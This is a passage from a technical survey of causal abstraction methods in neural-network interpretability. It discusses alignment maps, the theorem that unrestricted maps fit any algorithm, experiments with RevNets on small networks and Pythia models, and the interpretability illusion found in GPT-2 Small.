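Zaghw and colleagues prove that changes of coordinates within blocks preserve a constructive abstraction, while changes that mix blocks may break it. We can see why by following a single interchange intervention. Let u be the block of the variable we want to replace, v the block of another variable, and z the unassigned coordinates. The intervention turns (u_b, v_b, z_b) into (u_s, v_b, z_b), where the subscripts b and s stand for base and source.

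Suppose we describe the block by f(u) instead of u, where f has an inverse. The swap brings in f(u_s), and translating back gives u_s, so the network receives exactly the same activations as before. The value map only needs to undo f before it reads the variable. In DAS, turning the axes within a block replaces R with RQ for some rotation Q, and

(RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ.

DAS can therefore locate a variable's subspace, but the individual axes inside it have no significance. The same argument applies to changes within z.

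Changes that mix blocks, or mix a block with unassigned coordinates, are different. The table shows how swapping the variable's block affects the original coordinates for three such changes.

| Changed coordinate | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| u′ = u + g(z) | u becomes u_s + g(z_s) − g(z_b) |
| v′ = v + g(u) | u becomes u_s, and v becomes v_b + g(u_b) − g(u_s) |
| z′ = z + g(u) | u becomes u_s, and z becomes z_b + g(u_b) − g(u_s) |

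Mixing z into u can give the variable the wrong value. Mixing u into v can disturb the other variable, as happens when we switch from the quotient split to the parity split.

Mixing u into z is easier to overlook because it doesn't change the block of either variable. But it changes what the swap holds fixed, and therefore the direction the swap writes along. For example, when the second neuron is the unassigned coordinate, the swap can write along (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). The swap may also give z a value that never occurs with these values of u and v, and the original abstraction doesn't guarantee how the network behaves in that case.

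Each of these changes can be harmless. For example, mixing u into z doesn't affect the output if later computation ignores z.

### Replacing several variables at once

Aligning more variables leaves less freedom in the writing directions. Suppose we set one variable to a, using r₁ and w₁, which gives the vector h₁. We then set another variable to c, using r₂ and w₂, which gives h₂. The reading of the first variable is now

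r₁·h₂ = a + (r₁·w₂)(c − r₂·h₁).

If we set the first variable to a and then set the second, the first is certain to remain a only if r₁·w₂ = 0. The opposite order also requires r₂·w₁ = 0. Each further variable adds one such equation for w₁. With k one-dimensional variables in n dimensions, n − k numbers remain free in each writing direction, so the writing directions are fully determined only when k = n.

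Tests that replace one variable at a time do not impose these extra equations. They can also miss failures that occur only when two values change together. For example, suppose a layer stores two bits, p and q, along with a backup of each in unassigned coordinates. The network outputs p AND q unless both bits differ from their backups, in which case it uses the backups.

Replacing one bit creates at most one difference, so every single replacement gives the predicted answer. But if the base has p = q = 0 and both bits are set to 1 from two sources, the algorithm predicts 1, while the network uses the backups and outputs 0. Ordinary runs and single replacements reach only 12 of the 16 possible combinations of the four stored bits, and the failures are among the other four.

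### How many variables fit

With a rotation, a layer of n neurons can hold at most n variables. Continuous maps that bend the space have the same limit, because a theorem of topology rules out a continuous bijection between n-dimensional space and a space of any other dimension.

Discontinuous bijections have no such limit. We can split one real number into two by taking alternate decimal digits, so that 0.123456 becomes 0.135 and 0.246. (Numbers with two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, need a small correction.) Repeating this gives as many variables as we like. However, tiny changes in the original number can cause large jumps in the new variables. For example, going from 0.4999 to 0.5000 moves the second variable from 0.99 to 0.

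Whole numbers, as in the earlier example of changing one digit, avoid the topological limit because they are isolated points. But if a component has finitely many values, their number must equal the product of the numbers of values its variables can take. Six values can hold one two-valued and one three-valued variable, eight can hold three bits, and seven cannot be split. A 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible bit patterns, so even an arbitrary bijection can extract at most 16 variables from it.

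This matters for superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, but the features interfere little if only a few are active at once. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart. Their readings always add up to 0, so any two determine the third. A distributed alignment with a continuous map can include any two of these features, but not all three, as independent variables.

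Causal abstraction requires that we can set the variables in every combination, but superposition works because most combinations rarely occur. To study a layer in superposition, we can either align a different selection of features for each task or include all the features and accept inexact interventions.

A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to compute features from an activation vector and a separate decoder to reconstruct the vector from those features. Geiger and colleagues say that an autoencoder with no reconstruction error could be viewed as a bijective translation. Since the error is never zero in practice, they classify sparse autoencoders as approximate transformations of the network.

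Even perfect reconstruction would not be enough if there were more features than dimensions. For example, one neuron x can have two features, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The decoder subtracts the second from the first and always recovers x exactly. If x = 3, the features are 3 and 0. If we then set the second feature to 2 and keep the first at 3, the decoder returns x = 1, and encoding this gives the features 1 and 0. The second feature does not have the value we gave it, and the first has changed.

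The encoder in this example is one-to-one, but it isn't a bijection because it produces only some of the possible feature combinations. The autoencoder in RAVEL had four times as many features as dimensions, so at most a quarter of its features could be independent coordinates of a continuous bijection.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

The examples above show that several descriptions can fit, but not how often this happens in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

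They searched in two ways. In the algorithm-first search, they tried assigning the intermediate gates of a logic-gate algorithm to groups of neurons and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 such assignments, not counting redundant ones, with at least one for each algorithm.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still computed XOR after everything else was removed. There were on average 535.8 ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates that fitted their activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

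Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute a single logic gate. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search and from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

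A full search was impossible for a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can pass a value through several layers or store it twice, in which case both locations may be correct.

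Other explanations differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit listed in full, the same neuron with the same threshold appears in some labellings as an OR gate and in others as a copy of its first input. Its inputs are two neurons, labelled "not both bits are 1" and "neither bit is 1". An OR gate and a copy of the first input differ only when the first label is false and the second is true, which would require both bits to be 1 and both to be 0 at the same time.

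The IIA test is also fairly weak here, partly because Méloux and colleagues define it for one variable at a time. Two input bits give four inputs and 16 pairs of base and source, and the test checks a single output bit for each pair. Replacing two variables at once, from separate sources, would add 64 tests, which might eliminate some of the 159 assignments.

Still, the test rules out most algorithms. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR tried on another network of the same size, only four had a perfect alignment. But because more than one did, the test doesn't identify a unique algorithm. The algorithm-first search also used only whole neurons, so this ambiguity exists before we allow any change of coordinates, and allowing more maps can only add to the formulas that align perfectly.

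Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation just because it has one extra node. They suggest stricter tests based on causal abstraction, including a causal justification for leaving components out. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Several explanations may serve equally well if we only want to predict and control a network, but having more than one is harder to accept if we want to know which algorithm the network runs.

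### Two inputs that are always equal

A plainly wrong explanation can also go unnoticed when some situations never arise. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two input bits, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output copies X₃, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

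The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y₁ determines Y₂, and Y₂ determines the output. The post aligns Y₂ with X₃ and Y₁ with X₂, the input that has no effect on the output. Every permitted test succeeds. On the input (0, 0), for example, setting Y₂ to 1 makes the algorithm's output 1, and setting X₃ to 1 does the same in the model. The abstraction holds even though it presents X₂ as the cause of the output, and even though the algorithm would predict 0 on the input (1, 0), where the model outputs 1.

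The data don't determine even the reading direction, because X₁, X₂ and their average are equal on both permitted inputs. No measurement on those inputs can show which of the three we are reading. Changing X₂ alone would reveal a wrong choice, but the puzzle excludes unequal inputs.

One commenter replied that causal models always depend on assumptions about their inputs. For any finite set of inputs on which an abstraction holds, we can construct another model that behaves identically on that set but breaks the abstraction on one other input. The post's author agreed, and thought researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But their main complaint was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism, not that it fails to generalize.

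Another commenter suggested attaching the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so an explanation with a restricted scope can be useful. The author accepted that the condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. To find out which input the model uses, we need an experiment in which X₁ and X₂ differ.

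### What counts as setting a variable

Another difficulty is that we can often save a failed prediction by denying that we carried out the right intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his experiment only when A stays the same, and then declares her prediction confirmed.

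If only actions that leave A alone count as setting B, the prediction cannot fail, even if B actually causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that when we identify interventions in this circular way, every causal model that fits ordinary observations passes every test. They also prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements together force this result:

- An action with the same effects as one of the model's interventions counts as that intervention.
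- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- An action that creates dependencies the model does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one of these. For example, we can count any action that gives a variable the right value as an intervention on that variable, whatever else it changes.

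Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a stylized model of cholesterol. The two kinds, LDL and HDL, vary independently and by the same amount, and a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. If we record only total cholesterol, we would infer from the data that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5 on average. But raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, which falsifies the total-cholesterol model if we count this as setting the total.

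The total has the reading direction (1, 1) and several possible writing directions. Writing along (1, 0) raises the score by 2, and writing along (0, 1) lowers it by 1. A rotation would write along (0.5, 0.5), which raises the score by 0.5. This intervention agrees with the model, but it would hide that the total combines two quantities with opposite effects on the score.

Their results also explain why simplicity alone can't determine which intervention to choose. In another example, a figure stands at one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Odd positions give a reward of 1 and even positions a reward of −1. When the figure picks a position at random, the left side gives 1 two times out of three. "Go left" can mean two different actions, each the simplest by some standard. If it means choosing at random among positions 1, 2 and 3, a model based on the side alone predicts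 the reward correctly. If it means taking the shortest route to the left, the figure always ends up at position 2 and gets −1.

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a system has no unique causal representation, and that causal abstraction leads to an infinite regress unless we specify which actions count as which interventions. For a neural network, part of this is easy because overwriting an activation is an exact operation, but we still have to specify which overwrites count as setting a variable of the algorithm. A distributed alignment does this explicitly, since the alignment map determines the interventional for every value of every variable.

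But DAS chooses its alignment by searching for interventions that produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, which is close to what Sofia does and risks making the test circular. The test avoids this because the search allows only rotations and the experimenter can check the result on inputs not used in the search. DAS can therefore fail, as it did in the equality network, where it did not find the copy of the first object. This protection weakens as we allow more alignment maps, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that it largely disappears when we allow all of them.

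## Alignment maps with no restriction on their form

Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can fit one network. Sutter and colleagues later proved that if an alignment map can be any bijection, every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that performs the task and meets a few conditions. Finding an alignment is then no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

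### Interventions that inputs can produce

The theorem concerns input-restricted abstraction, which is Sutter and colleagues' name for a weaker relation than full distributed abstraction. The two models need to agree only under interventions that set variables to values the model can compute from some input. The run that supplies a value may itself contain interventions of this kind. For example, we can copy the value of Y₁ from a run on one source input into a run on a second, record a later variable in that second run, and copy its value into the run on the base input.

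The restriction excludes values that no input produces. In the thirteen-variable equality network, forcing A₁ to 200 made the network and the algorithm disagree. But A₁ never exceeds 1 when the inputs are 0 and 1, so an input-restricted abstraction does not have to hold when A₁ is 200. Lorenz and Tull define a similar relation, interchange abstraction, in which a constructive abstraction has to hold only on the states that interchange interventions create.

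DAS tests only interventions of this kind, so the theorem applies to the relation that researchers check in practice. The theorem does not cover the stricter relation in which an experimenter may set the new coordinates to any value.

### What the network has to satisfy

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them all in a numbered list. This is true of text, because there are finitely many strings of each length, and of digital images. It is not true of vectors of arbitrary real numbers.
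- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. ReLU neurons and narrow layers can break this condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialized transformer, the type of network behind most language models, meets it with probability 1 if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. They also cite work that reconstructs text from its embeddings as evidence that trained models come close.
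- From every layer, the rest of the network can produce every possible answer if we choose the activations suitably. A language model can fail here if its last layer has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, so that some tokens never come first. This seems to be rare in practice.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own neuron, in an order that respects the dependencies, and each layer needs at least one spare neuron. Large networks have room for most algorithms of interest, but not for one with more successive steps than the network has layers.
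- The network gives the right answer on every input. The two models therefore compute the same function, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the same task. Few real networks are perfect on every input.

The condition that different inputs have different activations excludes some of the earlier examples. In the thirteen-variable network, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set every hidden neuron to 0. Suppose we try to align the algorithm that copies the first object, and we take the value 1 for that copy from a source input. The algorithm then returns False for the base (0, 0, 0, 0) and True for the base (1, 1, 0, 0). But the network's hidden layers have the same activations for both bases, so no map can make the network's outputs differ.

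### How the proof works

Sutter and colleagues construct the alignment map one layer at a time:

1. Give each intermediate variable of the algorithm one coordinate in some layer, placing it after the variables it depends on. Leave at least one coordinate in each layer unassigned.
2. List all the activation vectors that the layer can have before any swap in that layer. There are countably many. Give each one new coordinates, chosen so that no two vectors share a value in any coordinate.
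3. Each coordinate now identifies the whole activation vector, and therefore the input and any earlier swaps. This determines the value of the algorithm's variable, so a value map exists.
4. Consider a swap, which combines the variable's coordinate from the source with the unassigned coordinate from the base. Together these hold everything the algorithm needs, so we can work out what it would answer.
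5. Find an unused activation vector from which the rest of the network gives that answer, and let the inverse of the alignment map send the swapped coordinates there.
6. Extend the map to a bijection on all the remaining vectors, then go on to the next layer.

Step 5 never runs out of vectors. Because the network is continuous, if one activation vector gives an answer clearly, all vectors in a small region around it give the same answer. That region contains uncountably many vectors, and the construction uses only countably many. When the algorithm has variables in several layers, the later layers must also keep the swapped states distinct so that no information is lost.

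### A network with four inputs

A small example shows how little the network contributes. The network computes the AND of two input bits, X₁ and X₂, by adding them. Two hidden neurons, A₁ and A₂, copy the bits, and the output is 1 if A₁ + A₂ is greater than 1.5 and 0 otherwise.

We will align the network with an algorithm that computes AND by comparing the two bits, which the network never does. The algorithm's intermediate variable V is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and its output is 1 if V is 0 and X₁ is 1.

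We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The alignment map sends the hidden vector for input k to the new coordinates P = k and Q = k. P is the block for V, and Q is unassigned. The value map sets V to 0 when P is 1 or 4, and to 1 when P is 2 or 3.

If we swap P, Q still comes from the base. In four of the 16 combinations of base and source, the two are the same, so the swap changes nothing. We can choose the activations for the other 12. Where the algorithm outputs 1, we pick a vector with a sum above 1.5, and elsewhere we pick one with a negative sum. The table gives A₁ and A₂ after each swap.

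| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−4, 0) | (0, 1) | (−5, 0) | (−6, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (−7, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (−8, 0) | (−9, 0) | (1, 1) |

All 16 vectors are different, so the map is one-to-one on them, and the IIA is 100%. No rotation can reach 100%. With the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), the answer should change to 1, but swapping along a single direction raises A₁ + A₂ to at most 1.21, and swapping the whole vector gives 0.

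To fill in the table, we had to run the algorithm and then look for activations that give its answer. We could align any other algorithm that computes AND using one intermediate variable by keeping the same P and Q and changing only the value map and the 12 chosen entries. The entries are independent of one another, so knowing 15 of them would not help us predict the 16th.

The construction in this example also barely relies on the assumption that the network solves the task. The network's own answers matter only in the four swaps where base and source are the same. If it were wrong on all four inputs, we could still make the other 12 of the 16 swaps come out right. With 1,000 inputs, the same construction would give an IIA of 99.9% for a network that is always wrong, as long as some activations produce each answer.

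The construction in the proof needs each coordinate to take a different value for every input, but real hardware stores numbers with limited precision. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token strings. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether comparable maps can be found for real networks.

### Learned maps on small networks

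Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on the hierarchical equality task with three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, and a greedy search assigns them to variables. The linear maps are orthogonal matrices, which are rotations with or without a reflection. The non-linear maps are reversible networks (RevNets). A RevNet divides a vector into two parts, and each layer adds a learned function of one part to the other. Subtracting that function's output undoes the step, so the whole map is a bijection.

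The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. For each algorithm, the experimenters trained the maps on 1,280,000 swaps and tested them on 10,000 others. They used the same three sets of variables as the original DAS study: both comparisons, the left comparison alone, and a copy of the first object.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms based on comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA for both was nearly perfect in every layer, so there was no longer any sign that the network combines the comparisons partway through.

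The most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80% for both comparisons even on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. Simpler maps matched them only as training progressed.

Accuracy for the copy of the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, which seems to conflict with the theorem. One possible reason is that the network loses information about the object and gives different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations. They then measured the smallest distance between activation vectors, separately for pairs of inputs that agree on both comparisons and pairs that do not.

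| Layer | Same comparisons | Different comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Second | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Third | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

In the input, the smallest distance is about twice as large when the comparisons differ as when they match, and by the third layer it is about 45 times as large. The network pushes together inputs that differ only in their objects, so a map must make very fine distinctions to recover the first object. The RevNet apparently lacked the capacity for this. Its IIA stayed below 55% even on the swaps it was trained on, but exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000 of them.

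Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, cite the failure of reversible networks (RevNets) to learn the required interventions as a sign of how hard such maps are to find. The RevNets failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object, and they learned maps for the other two algorithms.

None of this shows which algorithm the equality network uses, because it wasn't designed to use a particular one. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is True if the two objects in the middle pair are equal and the same holds for at least one other pair. One algorithm, "And-Or-And", checks whether the first and middle pairs are both equal and whether the middle and last pairs are both equal, then answers True if either check succeeds. The other, "And-Or", checks whether the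 middle pair is equal and whether at least one outer pair is equal, then answers True if both checks succeed.

In the layer where training had installed the algorithm, linear maps distinguished the two algorithms. The network trained on And-Or-And had a nearly perfect IIA for that algorithm and about 75% for And-Or. The network trained on And-Or had a nearly perfect IIA for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And. With RevNets, both networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the result on the equality network, because here the experimenters knew which algorithm each network had learned.

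### Learned maps on language models

In the second set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues gave the indirect object identification task to models from Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana".

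The proposed algorithm has one binary variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order the second time. If the second sentence starts with Juana, the order repeats and the answer is the second name, Kristi. If it starts with Kristi, the order reverses and the answer is Juana. The experimenters intervened on the middle layer, assigned half of its coordinates to the variable, and trained each map for two passes over a million swaps.

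Only the two larger models learned the task. But with an eight-layer RevNet as the alignment map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. The fully trained 31M and 70M models had a somewhat lower IIA than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, small models concentrate their activations in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

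How early in training the 410M model reaches a high IIA depends on the alignment map. The model begins to do the task at around step 3,000. The eight-layer RevNet gives a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. RevNets with one or two layers reach a perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map comes close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rises roughly as the model's accuracy does.

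Training the maps was sometimes difficult. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, so an experimenter who stopped early would have reported a failure. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410M model. In one run, the model never learned the task. In another, the model learned it, but even a RevNet found no good alignment, probably because the map needed more training.

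In these experiments, the training and test swaps used different sentences but many of the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the RevNet failed on the untrained 410M model but still gave a perfect IIA on the trained model, where the linear map also scored fairly high. The RevNet map for the untrained model had therefore probably learned something about particular names rather than a general way to change the order.

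### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if we allow every map, we find every variable, including those the network does not use.

The dilemma would matter less if networks stored everything linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against this. Non-linear probes recover the grammatical structure of sentences from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some small recurrent networks use "onion" representations, which are also non-linear.

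Some of these findings are weaker evidence against linear maps than others. Better decoding with a non-linear probe does not show that the model uses what the probe decodes. Circles and helices are curved, but each fits inside a flat subspace with a few dimensions. A rotation can isolate that subspace so that its activations can be copied from one run to another, which Feucht and colleagues did successfully for months and weekdays. Some researchers therefore interpret the linear representation hypothesis as allowing multidimensional features, provided the features combine by addition and scaling.

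The onion networks are a clearer exception, because symbols at different positions share directions and no rotation can separate them. No examples are known in pretrained large language models, but this is only weak evidence that none exist, because most searches have used linear maps and would not have found one.

It is hard to tell from a non-linear search whether a network stores the variables, as one of Sutter and colleagues' results illustrates. On the task with three pairs, the linear IIA for And-Or-And in the last two layers rose and then fell during ordinary training, while the RevNet's IIA stayed nearly perfect. They suggest that the network may have stored the variables in a simple form at first and in a non-linear form later. But RevNets often reached an IIA above 80% on this task before the network had learned anything, so their later success is poor evidence that the variables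 were still there.

### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers had the same argument about probes. A simple probe may miss information, while a complex one may learn the task itself and score well even if the network never organized the information in a useful way. Choosing between them requires knowing how networks represent information, which is what researchers were using probes to find out.

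Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate. We can test how easily a probe memorizes arbitrary labels and judge its score accordingly. We can report accuracy at many levels of complexity instead of one. We can measure how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help, which penalizes complicated probes. Or we can train probes without labels. None of these proposals ended the debate, though other researchers have since applied the memorization test to causal abstraction.

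Testing an alignment map on an untrained network is a similar check. The eight-layer RevNet does equally well on Pythia-410M before and after the model is trained, so its score is no evidence of what the model has learned. The linear map does much better after the model is trained. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. A linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map too may have learned part of the task.

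Reporting the simplest map that works would preserve some of this information. For Pythia-410M, that map gets simpler during training, which a single score from a large RevNet would not show. But if a linear map reaches 85% and a two-layer RevNet reaches 98%, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide whether the extra 13 points reflect non-linear storage or only a more capable map.

### Testing maps on new cases

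The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn the map from a sample or that it will work on inputs outside the sample. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and for this reason they think generalization should be central to causal abstraction.

The names experiment supports this, since the false alignment in the untrained model failed on new names, while the alignment in the trained model held. But success on new inputs of the same kind is not enough to rule out a false alignment. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so practically every test input is new, yet the maps for untrained networks still reached more than 80%. Sutter and colleagues say they do not know why their maps generalize so well.

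Testing for generalization also can't show which of two algorithms a trained network uses if both pass. On the networks with known algorithms, the RevNets matched the wrong algorithm on test swaps they had not seen in training.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if implementation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the original argument, because it applies even when implementation is defined to require matching causal relations.

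They nevertheless keep their permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even the strangest map provides what a causal explanation should, because we can use it to work out how to manipulate the network, what would happen if we did, and how to change one variable while leaving the others alone. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network in the terms of any algorithm we choose.

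In the four-input example, this control could make the network behave as though it compared its two bits, but only if we worked out every answer ourselves and chose activations to match. The recipe doesn't help us predict an answer we don't already know.

Geiger and colleagues do not claim that every implementation explains something. They think an implementation would give us almost everything we could ask for if we cared only about a fixed list of inputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we have not tried, how it will change with further training, and whether it can handle a task whose limits we have not defined exactly.

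They give the example of a child who can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child really uses the obvious equality algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. This expectation holds only if arrows feed into the same internal variable as faces. A map constructed case by case for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect that they do.

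There is some evidence that variables found with linear maps do support such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which these variables helped predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new versions put the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

A perfect fit can also be the wrong goal. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and so gives a wrong answer. Saying that the network misrepresents the pair assumes that it uses the ordinary equality algorithm imperfectly. An algorithm with this mistake built in would have a higher IIA, but Geiger and colleagues think the ordinary algorithm may still be the better explanation because it is simpler and may predict more.

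Their answer to the dilemma is that the right class of maps depends on the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation. This seems right, but an experimenter can't use it to decide in advance which maps to allow. It does suggest a way to compare two classes of maps afterwards, by checking which one leads to better predictions about new behaviour.

### Stricter tests and smaller families of maps

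Some researchers have looked for tests that require more than matching outputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compares IIA with dynamic causal consistency, which requires an explanation to predict a system's next internal states after an intervention. This test would detect an alignment that gets only the final output right. It would not by itself rule out the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because under those maps, every variable of the algorithm can be read from the network after every permitted swap.

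*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), which uses linear DAS to study how language models handle negation, also tests whether the model depends on the subspace that DAS finds. It replaces the subspace's coordinates with values from random examples and compares the effect with that of the same replacement in a random subspace of equal size. This is a useful check on a linear search, but the map in the four-input example would also pass a test of dependence. Random values of P often change the answer when X₁ is 1, because we chose the activations to make this happen.

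Limiting where swapped activations may lie would be more effective against that map, because the network never produces a vector such as (−9, 0) on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about interventions that produce such unusual states.

The most direct response is to restrict the maps before the search and state the restriction as part of the result. Sutter and colleagues define abstraction relative to a family of maps for this purpose. We then claim that a network implements an algorithm under rotations, for example, or under RevNets of a given size. If the family contains only the identity map, the definition reduces to the older theory. A smaller family makes the claim stronger, because fewer algorithms will fit by accident.

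Alignment maps can be restricted in ways other than requiring them to be linear or to be rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation by a pair of linear maps for each layer, one leading out of the layer and one leading back, neither of which may lengthen a vector. This limit prevents a map from amplifying a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal. Even so, the paper notes that the alignment between two given models is not unique. One entry in the BlackboxNLP shared task used a non-linear map that was deliberately less expressive than the full version, so it allowed only limited curvature.

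Any such choice needs a reason, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes justifying it by an assumption about how the data arose, treated as a precise statement of which features we find interesting. We might look for features that are statistically independent, or for ones whose distributions shift when the environment changes. For some of these assumptions, it is possible to prove when the features are unique. But different assumptions pick out different features, and a feature that is well defined in the data may play no part in how a particular network reaches its answers.

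Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is good reason to think that a network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they expect the experimenter to have to weigh accuracy against complexity. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) add in *Parasite Features* that linear maps, and even rotations, can also produce a convincing alignment with a variable that the network does not use.

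## False findings with linear alignment maps

The construction in Sutter and colleagues' 2025 theorem no longer works if we allow only rotations or other invertible linear maps, because a linear map cannot send each swapped activation vector wherever we choose. But a linear search can still succeed for the wrong reason, by combining a direction that separates the inputs with another that changes the output, even if the network never passes information from one to the other.

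### The interpretability illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an early version of this problem and called it an interpretability illusion. They illustrated it with a network that returns its input, a number x. Its three hidden neurons, H₁, H₂ and H₃, hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2H₂ + H₃.

H₃ carries the number to the output. H₁ also holds the number but has no effect on the output, so its direction is causally disconnected. Changing H₂ would change the output, but H₂ is always 0, so its direction is dormant.

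Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and we swap along the diagonal between H₁ and H₂. The two inputs differ by 4 in H₁ and are the same in H₂. The swap adds half of this difference to both neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied H₃ from the source. But the swap took the number from H₁, which has no effect on the output, and wrote it to H₂, which is normally 0.

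Makelov and colleagues' main experiment uses indirect object identification, the task that Sutter and colleagues later gave to the Pythia models. The right answer is whichever of two names appears only once. Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 Small does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seems to contribute little.

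Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in this feed-forward part and one in the residual stream, the running vector to which every part of the model adds its output. They then tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The table gives two scores. The first is the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. A fall of more than 100% means that the preference has reversed on average. The second is the share of swaps after which the model gave the other name.

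| What the swap replaces | Fall in preference | Other name given |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
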